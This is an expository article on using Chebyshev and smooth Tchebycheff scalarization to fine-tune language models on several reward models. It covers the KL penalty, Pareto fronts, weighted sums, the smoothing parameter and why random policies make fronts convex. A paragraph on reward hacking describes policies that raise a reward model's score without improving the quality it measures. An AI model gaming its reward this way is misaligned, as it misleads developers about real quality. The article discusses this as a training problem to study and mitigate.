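# Chebyshev and smooth Tchebycheff scalarization in multi-objective language model fine-tuning

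## Training a language model on several reward models at once

Chebyshev scalarization combines several objectives into one number. It scores an option by the objective that falls furthest short of its target, so excellent results on the other objectives do not improve the score. The method comes from the older field of multi-objective optimization. Researchers now use it to fine-tune language models on several goals at once, along with a softened version called smooth Tchebycheff (an alternative spelling of Chebyshev) scalarization.

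Developers usually want a chatbot to have several qualities, such as giving useful answers and refusing to help build a bomb. They commonly score these qualities with separate reward models, but the usual training algorithms accept only one number per response, so the scores have to be combined. The standard method is a weighted sum.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, its estimate of how good the response is. It is usually a language model itself, with a small output layer in place of the one that predicts words. Developers fit it to comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade either one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI work that set the pattern for later chatbots, had about 40 contractors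 rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs. For each pair, with y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the other, training minimizes

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where x is the prompt, r the reward model's score and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model of preferences: the gap between two scores is the log odds that a person would prefer one response to the other. A gap of zero means a coin flip, and a gap of 2.2 means about 90%.

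The loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to all of them leaves the fit unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, which is an arbitrary convention. Reward models are also fairly imprecise. Theirs predicted the choices of labelers outside the training data 69.6% of the time, though the labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

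The next step tunes the language model, or policy, to produce responses with high scores. Left alone, this process drifts towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting model:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π is the policy, π_ref the model that training started from, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its start. The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wrote as

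π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

With β = 0.1, if one response scores 0.1 above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt again has no effect. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and keeps the responses varied. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many training runs on checkable tasks such as mathematics are now done without the penalty.

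### Three ways to use the rewards

In online reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses during training and is updated to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each response's reward with a second network's prediction, and clips the objective to limit how far one batch of responses can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the second network's prediction with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that work). GRPO subtracts this average from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

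Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, then substituted this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. The normalizing constant cancels, leaving a classification loss that requires neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples.

Guided decoding uses the rewards during generation, without changing the policy's parameters. The simplest version, best-of-n, samples n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Other methods work token by token, for instance by mixing the next-token probabilities of several models, each specialized in one objective.

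Developers of large models now chain many such stages. Lambert describes recent recipes in which a lab trains specialist models for separate domains and then distills them into one model. Each specialist can still have several rewards of its own, so this mostly postpones the problem of combining goals.

### Trade-offs and the Pareto front

With m reward models, each response has a reward vector (r₁, …, r_m) instead of a single score. Averaging these vectors over many prompts and responses gives the policy's average reward vector. The rewards often conflict. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, observe that in Anthropic's widely used dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, harmless responses are generally not informative, and vice versa.

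Take four imaginary policies with these average scores:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 |

One vector dominates another if it is at least as high in every entry and higher in at least one. C dominates D, so nobody choosing by these two scores has a reason to pick D. Nothing dominates A, B or C, so they make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no reward can rise without another falling.

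The front is non-convex, meaning it has a dent, because C lies below the straight line from A to B, which passes through (0.5, 0.5). If C scored 0.6 on both counts, it would lie above the line, and the front would bulge outward and be convex. The fronts of real language models may not have dents, because a policy that chooses at random between two outcomes can reach average scores between theirs.

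Researchers often compare whole fronts by hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of points dominates, measured from a fixed reference point that every point in the set matches or exceeds. With two rewards, this is an area. Measured from (0, 0), A and B together cover 0.17. Adding C raises the total to 0.26, and adding D doesn't change it. Hypervolume depends on the reference point and on the units, so multiplying one reward by ten makes every hypervolume ten times larger. Comparing hypervolumes across papers is therefore of little use unless both papers use the same reward models, scaling and reference point.

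### The weighted sum and two complaints against it

Linear scalarization gives each reward r_i a non-negative preference weight λ_i, with the weights summing to one, and optimizes λ₁r₁ + … + λ_m r_m. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the common method, which replaces the single reward with this weighted sum, keeps the KL penalty, and repeats training with different weights to trace a front. Gupta and colleagues traced theirs using eleven weightings of two rewards, from all the weight on one to all the weight on the other in steps of 0.1.

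A weighted sum combines the rewards into one number, so existing training code runs unchanged. If every weight is positive, any policy that maximizes the sum is on the Pareto front, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. The old drawback was having to train a new model for each set of weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, instead write the weights into the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and train one model to follow them, using about a tenth of the compute needed for separate models. Their method searches for the weights on which the current policy performs worst and trains more on those, but the reward for each response is still a weighted sum.

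Critics' first objection to adding rewards is that a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. One response beats a reference answer with probability 0.9 on both property A and property B. Another beats it with probability 0.45 on A and 0.99 on B. In log odds, the first scores 2.20 on each property, and the second scores −0.20 and 4.60. Both add up to about 4.4, so training on the sum does not favour the balanced response, although the other is worse than the reference on A. The paper proposes passing each reward, measured relative to its reference answer, through a log-sigmoid function before adding. Gains above the reference then soon add little to the sum, and with β = 1 training favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

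Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, make the same objection and add that a sum also gives full credit for raising a reward that is already satisfactory. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the sum of helpfulness and a reshaped harmlessness reward, which had double the slope below a threshold and was logarithmic above it. With a larger Gemma model as judge, their model won 75% of the decided comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness against a model they trained on the plain sum. This is decent evidence that the plain sum can be improved on. But the plain sum weighted the rewards equally, without tuning, while the settings of the reshaped reward were chosen by grid search. A weighted sum with more weight on harmlessness might have recovered part of the gain.

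The other complaint about weighted sums is that they can miss policies on the front. If helpfulness has weight λ and harmlessness has weight 1−λ in the table of four policies, A scores 0.1 + 0.8λ and B scores 0.9 − 0.8λ, so the higher of the two scores is always at least 0.5. C always scores 0.4, so no weighted sum selects it, even though it is on the front. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this geometrically. The weights fix the tilt of a flat surface, and optimization slides that surface outward until it last touches the set of possible outcomes. A flat surface cannot reach points inside a dent in the set's boundary. *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions* (2023) traces this result to Das and Dennis in 1997, and also shows that weighted sums can find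 every point when the problem is convex. Chebyshev scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from a target, can select points in a dent, as *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes. In the table, comparing each policy's lower score is enough to favor C over A and B, since C's lower score is 0.4 and theirs are both 0.1.

The geometric complaint and the complaint about offsetting are separate. If the front is convex, the geometric complaint does not apply, because a developer who dislikes the balance between average scores can change the weights to get a different one. The complaint about offsetting still partly applies, because the same weights are used for every prompt. A dangerous answer's low safety score can still be offset by its own helpfulness score or by good behaviour on other questions.

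### What a better rule would have to show

The case for replacing the weighted sum turns on four questions: coverage, stability, reward scale and reward hacking.

The new rule improves coverage only if it reaches trade-offs that no weighted sum reaches, and a better-looking front does not prove that it does. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. In one GRPO set-up, their hypervolume-guided method raised average accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 and cut the average response from 701 tokens to 619. But the method only multiplies the usual weighted sum by a common factor, which grows when training finds a new point on the front. The relative weights stay fixed, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation should cancel a common factor completely. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from reaching trade-offs that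 a weighted sum cannot, and some of it may be noise between runs.

Reinforcement learning on language models is prone to instability even with one reward, and Zhou and colleagues point out that conflicting objectives make it worse. A rule that puts most of the weight on the worst-off dimension may also change the direction of training whenever a different dimension becomes the worst. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a smooth-maximum rule inside PPO as the best-motivated nonlinear option in theory, but lists the attempt under "empirical failure modes".

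Reward scale affects every rule, but in different ways. Under GRPO, a weighted sum is sensitive to each reward's spread. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses several rewards in a system that converts symbolic music into programs, warns that high-variance rewards can dominate when GRPO normalizes after summing. *GDPO* (2026) instead normalizes each reward within the group before adding them. Moving a reward's zero point does not affect how a weighted sum compares responses, because it shifts every total equally. It can, however, change the result of a rule based on the lowest score, because adding 2 to every harmlessness score may make a different dimension the worst. Comparison data do not determine the zero point, so anyone using such a rule has to choose it.

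Reward hacking means raising a reward model's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues saw it when they trained on a plain sum of rewards. As they loosened the KL penalty and the policy moved further from its starting point, quality according to a separate evaluator began to fall. Rules that prioritize the lowest score could help, because they stop rewarding further increases in a score that is already good. They could also do harm, because they focus training on one reward model at a time, and its score may be the lowest because that reward model is wrong.

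## How Chebyshev and smooth Tchebycheff scores work

Chebyshev scalarization needs a target for every reward. Together the targets form the ideal point z* = (z*₁, …, z*_m). The shortfall on reward i is z*_i − r_i, where r_i is the policy's average score. The rule multiplies each shortfall by its preference weight λ_i and counts only the largest product:

minimize max_i λ_i (z*_i − r_i)

The name refers to the Chebyshev distance, which is the largest difference between two points in any one coordinate. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the rule to work by Bowman in 1976 and by Steuer and Choo in 1983. The paper writes the rule for losses, where lower is better, but putting a minus sign in front of a reward turns it into a loss.

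The ideal point usually lies slightly beyond what any policy can reach. Lin and colleagues take the best value each objective can reach on its own and improve it by a small margin, which keeps every shortfall above zero. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) instead rescales each reward to the range 0 to 1 and sets every target to the same value above 1. Moving a target has the same effect as moving the zero point of its reward.

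Preference weights also have a different meaning in the Chebyshev score than in a weighted sum. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, a weighted sum counts one point of helpfulness as much as four points of harmlessness. Under mild conditions, all the weighted shortfalls are equal at the Chebyshev optimum, so the same weights give a helpfulness shortfall a quarter the size of the harmlessness shortfall. If one weighted shortfall were larger than the rest, the policy could usually reduce it by slightly increasing the others.

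### Reaching into a dent

Take policies A and B from the earlier table, with a slightly better C:

- A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness.
- B scores 0.1 and 0.9.
- C scores 0.45 on both.

Suppose the developer has to pick one of the three and cannot mix them at random. As with the earlier C, no weighted sum ranks the option with 0.45 first, because 0.45 is still below 0.5.

With the ideal point at (1, 1) and both weights at 0.5, A has shortfalls of 0.1 and 0.9, so its Chebyshev score is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. B has the same score. C has two shortfalls of 0.55 and scores 0.275. Lower is better, so C ranks first.

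The Chebyshev score can select any point on the Pareto front in the same way. If the weights are inversely proportional to the point's shortfalls, its weighted shortfalls are all equal. An outcome with a lower maximum would then need a smaller shortfall on every reward, so the original point could not have been on the front. This argument holds for a front of any shape. *SURFACE* (2026) describes the same coverage using rays from the ideal point to the front, also without assuming convexity. Geometrically, the Chebyshev rule replaces the weighted sum's flat surface with a corner, which can fit into a dent in the front.

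*SURF* (2026) checks this numerically on two standard non-convex test fronts, a parabola and a quarter circle. With evenly spaced weights, a weighted sum found only the two endpoints, while the Chebyshev rule found 16 distinct points, unevenly spaced along the front. The test used curves with known formulas and an almost exhaustive search, so it confirms the geometry but does not show whether a neural network could learn these points.

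### Weakly Pareto points and the augmented rule

Minimizing the Chebyshev score can also select outcomes that are not on the Pareto front. An outcome is weakly Pareto optimal if no other outcome beats it on every reward. Such an outcome may not be Pareto optimal, because another outcome may match it on some rewards and beat it on the rest. According to a theorem that Lin and colleagues attribute to Choo and Atkins (1983), an outcome is weakly Pareto optimal exactly when it minimizes the Chebyshev score for some set of weights.

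*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five options and two rewards. Two of the options score 0.8 on the first reward, but one scores 0.7 on the second and the other scores 0.2, so nobody should choose the other. With an ideal point of (1, 1) and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted shortfalls are 0.16 and 0.06 for the better option and 0.16 and 0.16 for the worse one. The larger shortfall is 0.16 for both, so they tie on the Chebyshev score.

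If the optimum is unique, it is certain to be Pareto optimal. But Neussel and Stein (2026), in *Attainability of properly efficient points via weighted norm scalarization*, point out that uniqueness is hard to verify by computation. The usual remedy is the augmented Chebyshev rule, which adds a small linear term:

minimize max_i λ_i (z*_i − r_i) + ρ Σ_i (z*_i − r_i)

Here ρ is a small positive number. With ρ = 0.01, the good option scores 0.165 and the bad one 0.170, which breaks the tie in favor of the good option.

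Neussel and Stein note that the augmented rule characterizes the "properly efficient" outcomes. These are points on the front where, for some fixed K, any gain in one reward comes with a loss in another at least 1/K as large. The rule therefore leaves out points where a developer could get a large gain in one reward for a vanishingly small loss in the others, which seems a minor drawback. A large ρ is a bigger problem, because it makes the rule behave more like a weighted sum. In the example with A, B and C, the augmented rule picks C only while ρ is below 1.75.

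### Replacing the maximum with a log-sum-exp

The linear term does not remove the rule's other difficulty, the kinks in the maximum. The slope jumps wherever two weighted shortfalls tie, and the optimum is normally at such a tie. Training can then change direction each time a different reward becomes the worst, and Lin and colleagues show the resulting zigzag on a two-objective problem. For convex objectives, a subgradient method, the standard choice for functions with kinks, takes on the order of 1/ε² steps to get within ε of the optimum, compared with on the order of 1/ε for smooth functions. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 steps against 100, ignoring constants.

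Engineers can avoid the kink by minimizing a separate number t, under the constraint that no weighted shortfall exceeds t. Neussel and Stein object that this moves non-convex objectives into the constraints, where solvers find them harder to handle. Lin and colleagues smooth the maximum instead:

minimize μ log Σ_i exp( λ_i (z*_i − r_i) / μ )

The exponential magnifies the differences between the weighted shortfalls, so the largest weighted shortfall dominates the sum. The logarithm then returns the sum to the original scale. The smoothing parameter μ controls how strongly the largest term dominates.

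The smooth score is never below the Chebyshev score and never more than μ log m above it. The sum of the exponentials is at least its largest term and at most m times that term, and taking logarithms gives the two bounds. With two rewards and μ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.069, which it reaches when the weighted shortfalls are equal.

If all the objectives are convex and μ is chosen suitably, Lin and colleagues' method needs only about 1/ε steps to get within ε of the original, unsmoothed optimum. The training objectives of neural networks are not convex, so the guarantee is only local. Wherever the gradient of the smooth score is zero, some weighted average of the objectives' separate gradients is also zero. Every Pareto optimum meets this condition, but points that are not optimal can meet it too. Competing gradient-based methods offer the same guarantee.

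Smoothing also removes the need for the extra linear term. Every reward contributes to the sum of exponentials, so if all the weights are positive, improving any reward lowers the score. Lin and colleagues prove that every optimum is then Pareto optimal, and Neussel and Stein prove the stronger result that every optimum is properly efficient. In the tied example from Qiu and colleagues, smoothing with μ = 0.1 gives the good option a score of 0.191 and the bad one a score of 0.229.

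Lin and colleagues tried the method on ordinary multi-task learning, with equal weights on all tasks. In one test, a network learned three tasks on images of rooms: labelling objects, estimating depth and predicting the orientation of surfaces. They compared each method with separate networks for each task and averaged the relative change in performance:

| Training rule | Three tasks on room images | Eleven molecular properties |
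|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +0.9% | −146% |
| Chebyshev | −5.7% | −252% |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | +8.5% | −58% |

The unsmoothed rule did worse than the plain sum on both benchmarks, so it would be a poor default for training a network. The smooth rule did much better than either. But the benchmarks are supervised tasks with known answers, and the objectives are much noisier when a language model learns from scores of its own responses.

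### What the smoothing parameter does to the gradient

The gradient of the smooth score shows how it divides attention between rewards. A step that lowers the score moves the policy's parameters in the direction

Σ_i w_i λ_i ∇r_i, where w_i = exp( λ_i (z*_i − r_i) / μ ) / Σ_j exp( λ_j (z*_j − r_j) / μ )

The inner weights w_i are a softmax of the weighted shortfalls, so they are positive, sum to one, and give the most weight to the largest weighted shortfall. At any given moment, the rule trains on a weighted sum with weights w_i λ_i instead of λ_i. Because the preference weights λ_i are fixed, only the inner weights change as the rewards change.

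Training on the combined score needs only one backward pass through the network per step. Methods that compare the separate gradients at each step are often slower. One of them, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, took 5.7 times as long as the smooth rule on the molecular benchmark.

Policy A shows the effect of μ. Its weighted shortfalls are 0.05 on helpfulness and 0.45 on harmlessness. With μ = 0.1, the inner weights are 0.02 and 0.98, so nearly all the training goes into harmlessness. With μ = 1, they are 0.40 and 0.60, and the rule has become almost indifferent to which reward is worse. The change is enough to alter the choice between A, B and C:

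| Rule, with equal preference weights | A and B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (higher is better) | 0.500 | 0.450 | A or B |
| Chebyshev (lower is better) | 0.450 | 0.275 | C |
| Smooth, μ = 0.1 (lower is better) | 0.452 | 0.344 | C |
| Smooth, μ = 1 (lower is better) | 0.963 | 0.968 | A or B |

The choice switches at a μ of about 0.79. As μ grows further, each inner weight approaches 1/m, so the rewards' relative weights depend only on the preference weights. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention* describes the smooth rule as running from the Chebyshev rule at small μ to the weighted sum at large μ. At large μ, the score also includes a constant, μ log m, and a factor of 1/m, but neither changes the ranking of outcomes.

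A paper that reports using smooth Tchebycheff scalarization may therefore be using something close to a weighted sum, if μ is large compared with the differences between weighted shortfalls. A μ of 1 is large when the rewards run from 0 to 1, but could be small when they run from 0 to 100.

### How small μ has to be

If the front is convex, every point on it is optimal for some preference weights, whatever the value of μ. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) adds that when the attainable average rewards form a convex polytope (a flat-sided shape without dents), each set of positive weights has exactly one best reward vector. With a weighted sum, all the points on a flat face can tie for best.

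For non-convex fronts, Lin and colleagues prove that there is a threshold μ* below which the smooth rule still reaches every Pareto point with some choice of weights. The rule's contours have rounded corners, and a corner must be sharper than a dent in the front to reach the points inside it. The corner's curvature grows in proportion to 1/μ, so a small enough μ works if the front's curvature is bounded. The proof therefore assumes a smooth front with bounded second derivatives, and it doesn't give a practical way to calculate μ*.

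Neussel and Stein call this assumption quite restrictive, since even problems with only linear objectives and constraints typically have fronts with corners. They construct a front with a dent that narrows to a sharp point, and prove that a related rule with smooth level lines cannot reach the tip at any setting. The same argument applies to smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, because the rounded corners of its level lines, however tight, cannot fit all the way into a sharp point. Unsmoothed Chebyshev scalarization can reach the tip.

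A positive threshold is easier to establish when the set of outcomes is finite, as it is with A, B and C. Qiu and colleagues prove that one exists for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. In their finite setting, such policies can produce only finitely many reward vectors.

Neussel and Stein also give a bound that a developer could calculate, if approximate coverage is enough. Rescale the shortfalls to lie between 0 and 1, and choose a tolerance ε and a limit K on the exchange between rewards. Then any

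μ < ε / (K log m)

is small enough. For every point on the front that respects the limit K, there are weights for which every optimum of the smooth rule lies within ε of that point on each reward. With two rewards, K = 10 and ε = 0.1, μ has to be below 0.014. Their preference weights need not sum to one, and rescaling them so that they do cuts the permitted μ at least by half again. The bound covers the worst case, so a larger μ will often do, as it does for A, B and C.

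Researchers pick μ by trial. Lin and colleagues compared four values between 0.01 and 1 on five engineering design problems and found that none was best for all five. On the design of a rocket injector, μ = 1 gave a worse front than the unsmoothed rule, while the three smaller values gave better ones. Lowering μ gradually during training brought no clear improvement, and they settled on a fixed value. A smaller μ covers a non-convex front better, but it also makes the gradient change more abruptly, which smoothing is meant to prevent.

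The same work includes a direct test of coverage on three artificial problems with non-convex fronts. A small network took preference weights as input and learned to output the best solution for them. With a weighted sum, the learned fronts fell short of the true hypervolume by 0.17 to 0.25, compared with 0.007 to 0.015 with the Chebyshev rule and 0.006 to 0.012 with the smooth one. Almost all of the improvement here came from replacing the weighted sum with the Chebyshev rule, and smoothing added a little more.

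### An adversary that chooses the inner weights

There is another way to write the Chebyshev rule, and it suggests a different training method. A weighted average of several numbers can never exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when all the weight is on that number. So

max_i λ_i (z*_i − r_i) = max_w Σ_i w_i λ_i (z*_i − r_i)

where w ranges over all sets of non-negative weights that sum to one. Minimizing the Chebyshev score is then a game between two players. The policy tries to make the weighted sum of shortfalls small, and an adversary chooses the inner weights that make it as large as possible. The adversary's best response is to put everything on the worst reward.

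Qiu and colleagues show that the smooth rule is the same game with an entropy bonus for the adversary:

max_w [ Σ_i w_i λ_i (z*_i − r_i) − μ Σ_i w_i log w_i ]

Entropy, −Σ w_i log w_i, is highest when the weights are equal and zero when one reward has all the weight. The adversary now gains from spreading its weights, and μ sets how much. Setting the derivatives to zero, with the weights constrained to sum to one, gives w_i proportional to exp(λ_i(z*_i − r_i)/μ), which is the softmax from the gradient. For policy A with μ = 0.1, the weighted average of the shortfalls is 0.443 and the entropy bonus is 0.009, which add up to the 0.452 in the table.

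This form is convenient for reinforcement learning because, when the inner weights are fixed, the objective is an ordinary weighted sum. Qiu and colleagues alternate between updating the policy on the current weighted sum and using mirror ascent to raise the inner weights of rewards with large weighted shortfalls. They prove that after T rounds the error from learning the inner weights is on the order of 1/√T without the entropy bonus and 1/(μT) with it. The total error still shrinks only as 1/√T, because the algorithm also has to explore an unknown environment. Their guarantee applies to a random mixture of all the policies from the run, in an environment with finitely many states and actions, so it does not cover the final checkpoint of a language model.

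Games of this kind can also cycle. Lin and colleagues point out that when both players follow their gradients, they may fail to settle even in a very simple game where one player chooses x to minimize the product xy and the other chooses y to maximize it. They tested a method designed to damp these cycles on the molecular benchmark. It scored −219%, somewhat better than the plain Chebyshev rule's −252% but far worse than the smooth rule's −58%. The smooth rule calculates the adversary's best response exactly at each step, so its inner weights always match the current policy.

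That calculation requires accurate shortfalls. Lin and colleagues analyse exact objective values and leave a theory for noisy ones to future work, though they trained on small random batches in their multi-task experiments. An error of 0.1 in one weighted shortfall changes the ratio between two inner weights by a factor of 2.7 when μ = 0.1 and about 22,000 when μ = 0.01.

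## Whether linear weights miss any trade-offs when policies are random

In the example with A, B and C, Chebyshev scalarization beat the weighted sum only because the developer had to pick one of the three rather than mix them at random. Language models normally sample their responses, so mixing is possible. If a developer tosses a coin for every prompt and answers with A on heads and B on tails, the average score is 0.5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. C averages 0.45 on both, so the coin toss dominates it. Once mixing is allowed, C is not on the Pareto front, so the weighted sum misses no Pareto-optimal trade-off by excluding it.

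### Why random mixing removes dents

The same thing happens with any pair of policies, and the proof takes four steps.

1. Take two policies, π_a and π_b. Pick π_a with probability p and π_b otherwise, then sample the whole response from the one picked. The mixture, π_p = p·π_a + (1−p)·π_b, is itself a probability distribution over responses, so it is a policy too.
2. In place of a KL penalty, training can use a budget that KL(π‖π_ref) may not exceed, as in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). The divergence of a mixture is at most the average of the two divergences, p·KL(π_a‖π_ref) + (1−p)·KL(π_b‖π_ref). If both policies are within the budget, so is every mixture of them. The policies within the budget therefore form a convex set.
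3. The average of reward i for a prompt x is Σ_y π(y|x)·r_i(x, y), which is linear in π. A mixture's average rewards are therefore exactly the average of the two policies' rewards, weighted by p and 1−p. So the attainable average reward vectors form a convex set as well: the straight line between any two of them consists of attainable vectors.
4. Let v be a point on the Pareto front. No attainable vector is higher than v on every reward. The vectors that are higher on every reward also form a convex set, and a flat surface can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap. This surface passes through v, and its tilt gives a set of weights for which no attainable vector has a higher weighted sum than v. None of the weights is negative, because the region of better vectors extends upwards without limit in every reward.

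Every Pareto point is therefore optimal for some weighted sum. This also holds when training uses a fixed KL penalty instead of a budget, because a mixture's penalty is never more than the average of the two penalties.

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a method for training one model that adjusts to any set of preference weights, proves this for language models. The proof uses a lemma that the mixture's objective, including the KL penalty, equals the average of the two policies' objectives. This isn't quite right, because the mixture's penalty is usually smaller than the average, but the proof still holds because a smaller penalty only improves the mixture's objective. The paper also applies the lemma to DPO, where the mixture's objective can fall below the average and the proof can fail. Averaging the two policies' log-probabilities instead of their probabilities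 repairs the argument, because the DPO objective is concave in log-probabilities.

A single language model can represent the mixture without a coin flip. Its next-token probabilities are a weighted average of A's and B's. A's weight is proportional to p times the probability that A would have written the text so far, and B's is proportional to 1−p times the same probability for B. After a few words that are typical of A but not B, B's weight is close to zero, and the rest of the response reads like A. Averaging the two models' next-token probabilities equally at every token gives a different policy. A developer who has both models can also skip training a single model and send each prompt to A or B at random.

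The argument also applies to the Chebyshev rule. If the rule compares average rewards, some weighted sum selects the same optimum, except in the weakly Pareto cases. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that maximizing the lowest reward gives a policy that is optimal for a well-chosen weighted sum, and that the weights can be found by minimizing a convex function. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) finds a similar result when one reward is maximized and others, such as safety, must reach a threshold. The optimal policy is then the one for a weighted sum with the right multipliers. When applied to average rewards, these rules therefore search for weights automatically, which can save a developer a lot of trial and error because nobody knows the right weights before training.

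### Control over which point training finds

Convexity is harder to see in tasks with several steps, because changing the action probabilities in one state also changes how often the policy reaches the others. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved that the set of attainable values is convex for policies that choose actions at random, with fixed probabilities in each state. They write that researchers had believed for more than a decade that this set was irregularly shaped, and that this was the main reason for thinking weighted sums could not find the whole front. Convexity also follows from older work on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, because average reward is linear in those frequencies.

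Weighted sums still often find few points in practice. Lu, Herman and Yu attribute this to the algorithms' preference for deterministic policies and to numerical instability. Qiu and colleagues prove that in a finite environment the attainable set is a convex polytope, so the front has flat faces. For almost any set of weights, the optimum is a corner. The other points on a face are optimal only for one exact set of weights, which scores every point on that face equally.

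The simplest case is a choice between two responses that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). The Pareto front is the line segment between these scores. With equal weights, every mixture has a weighted sum of 0.5, so the optimizer may return any of them. With unequal weights, it always picks the response that scores higher on the more heavily weighted objective. The Chebyshev rule has one best mixture for each set of positive weights. With the ideal point at (0.8, 0.8), equal weights give a half-and-half mixture, while weights of 0.25 and 0.75 produce the second response a quarter of the time, for an average score of (0.35, 0.65).

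Qiu and colleagues compare the rules on coverage, on this kind of control, and on whether positive preference weights guarantee a Pareto optimal result:

| Rule | Pareto points reached, random policies | Pareto points reached, deterministic policies | Control over the point | Positive weights guarantee a Pareto point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | All | Some | Weaker | Yes |
| Chebyshev | All | All | Yes | No |
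| Smooth Tchebycheff | All, for any μ | All, if μ is small enough | Yes | Yes |

With random policies, all three rules can reach the same trade-offs, so the remaining reason to use a Chebyshev rule is control over which trade-off is chosen. This is an advantage when the front has flat faces, but a KL penalty largely removes it, because the penalized weighted sum has only one optimal policy for each set of weights. Lu, Herman and Yu recommend a similar remedy, adding a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to the reward.

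In the example with two responses, suppose the starting model gives each response half the time and β is 0.1. The weighted sum then gives the second response with probability σ(0.6(λ₁ − λ₂)/β), where σ is again the logistic function. Weights of 0.41 and 0.59 produce nearly the same quarter-to-three-quarters mixture that the Chebyshev rule found. However, of eleven evenly spaced weightings, eight put more than 90% of the probability on a single response, so a developer who tried only those eleven might conclude that the weighted sum can't reach the middle of the front.

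*SURF* deals with this by keeping the weighted sum but choosing the weights according to how fast the solution moves along the front. One of its tests trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to summarize Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and faithfulness and a KL penalty. With evenly spaced weights, the longest gap between neighbouring points was 5.9 times the shortest. Adjusting the weights cut the ratio to 2.9, though this figure was very noisy. The hypervolume rose from 3.76 to 4.03, with a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on each, so the gain in overall quality is uncertain.

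Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, consider policies whose expected costs must stay below fixed caps. Each cap cuts the polytope with another flat plane, and what remains is still a convex polytope, provided that some policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its cap. They prove that the smooth rule reaches every point on the safe front for any μ, and that all its optimal policies for given positive weights have the same average rewards. Because this polytope is convex, a weighted sum can also reach the whole safe front, with the same weakness on flat faces. The caps apply to expected costs, so a policy that is usually very safe but occasionally dangerous can satisfy them.

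### Deterministic policies

The proof fails at its first step if the policy is not allowed to randomize. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this case in Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world where a submarine receives a penalty of one for each step and deeper treasures are worth more. Their version has ten Pareto points on a non-convex front. They trained Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, with eleven weightings of treasure and time. The weighted sum found only the two extreme points, and the Chebyshev rule found three points. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many solutions in one run instead of combining the objectives into one number, found nine.

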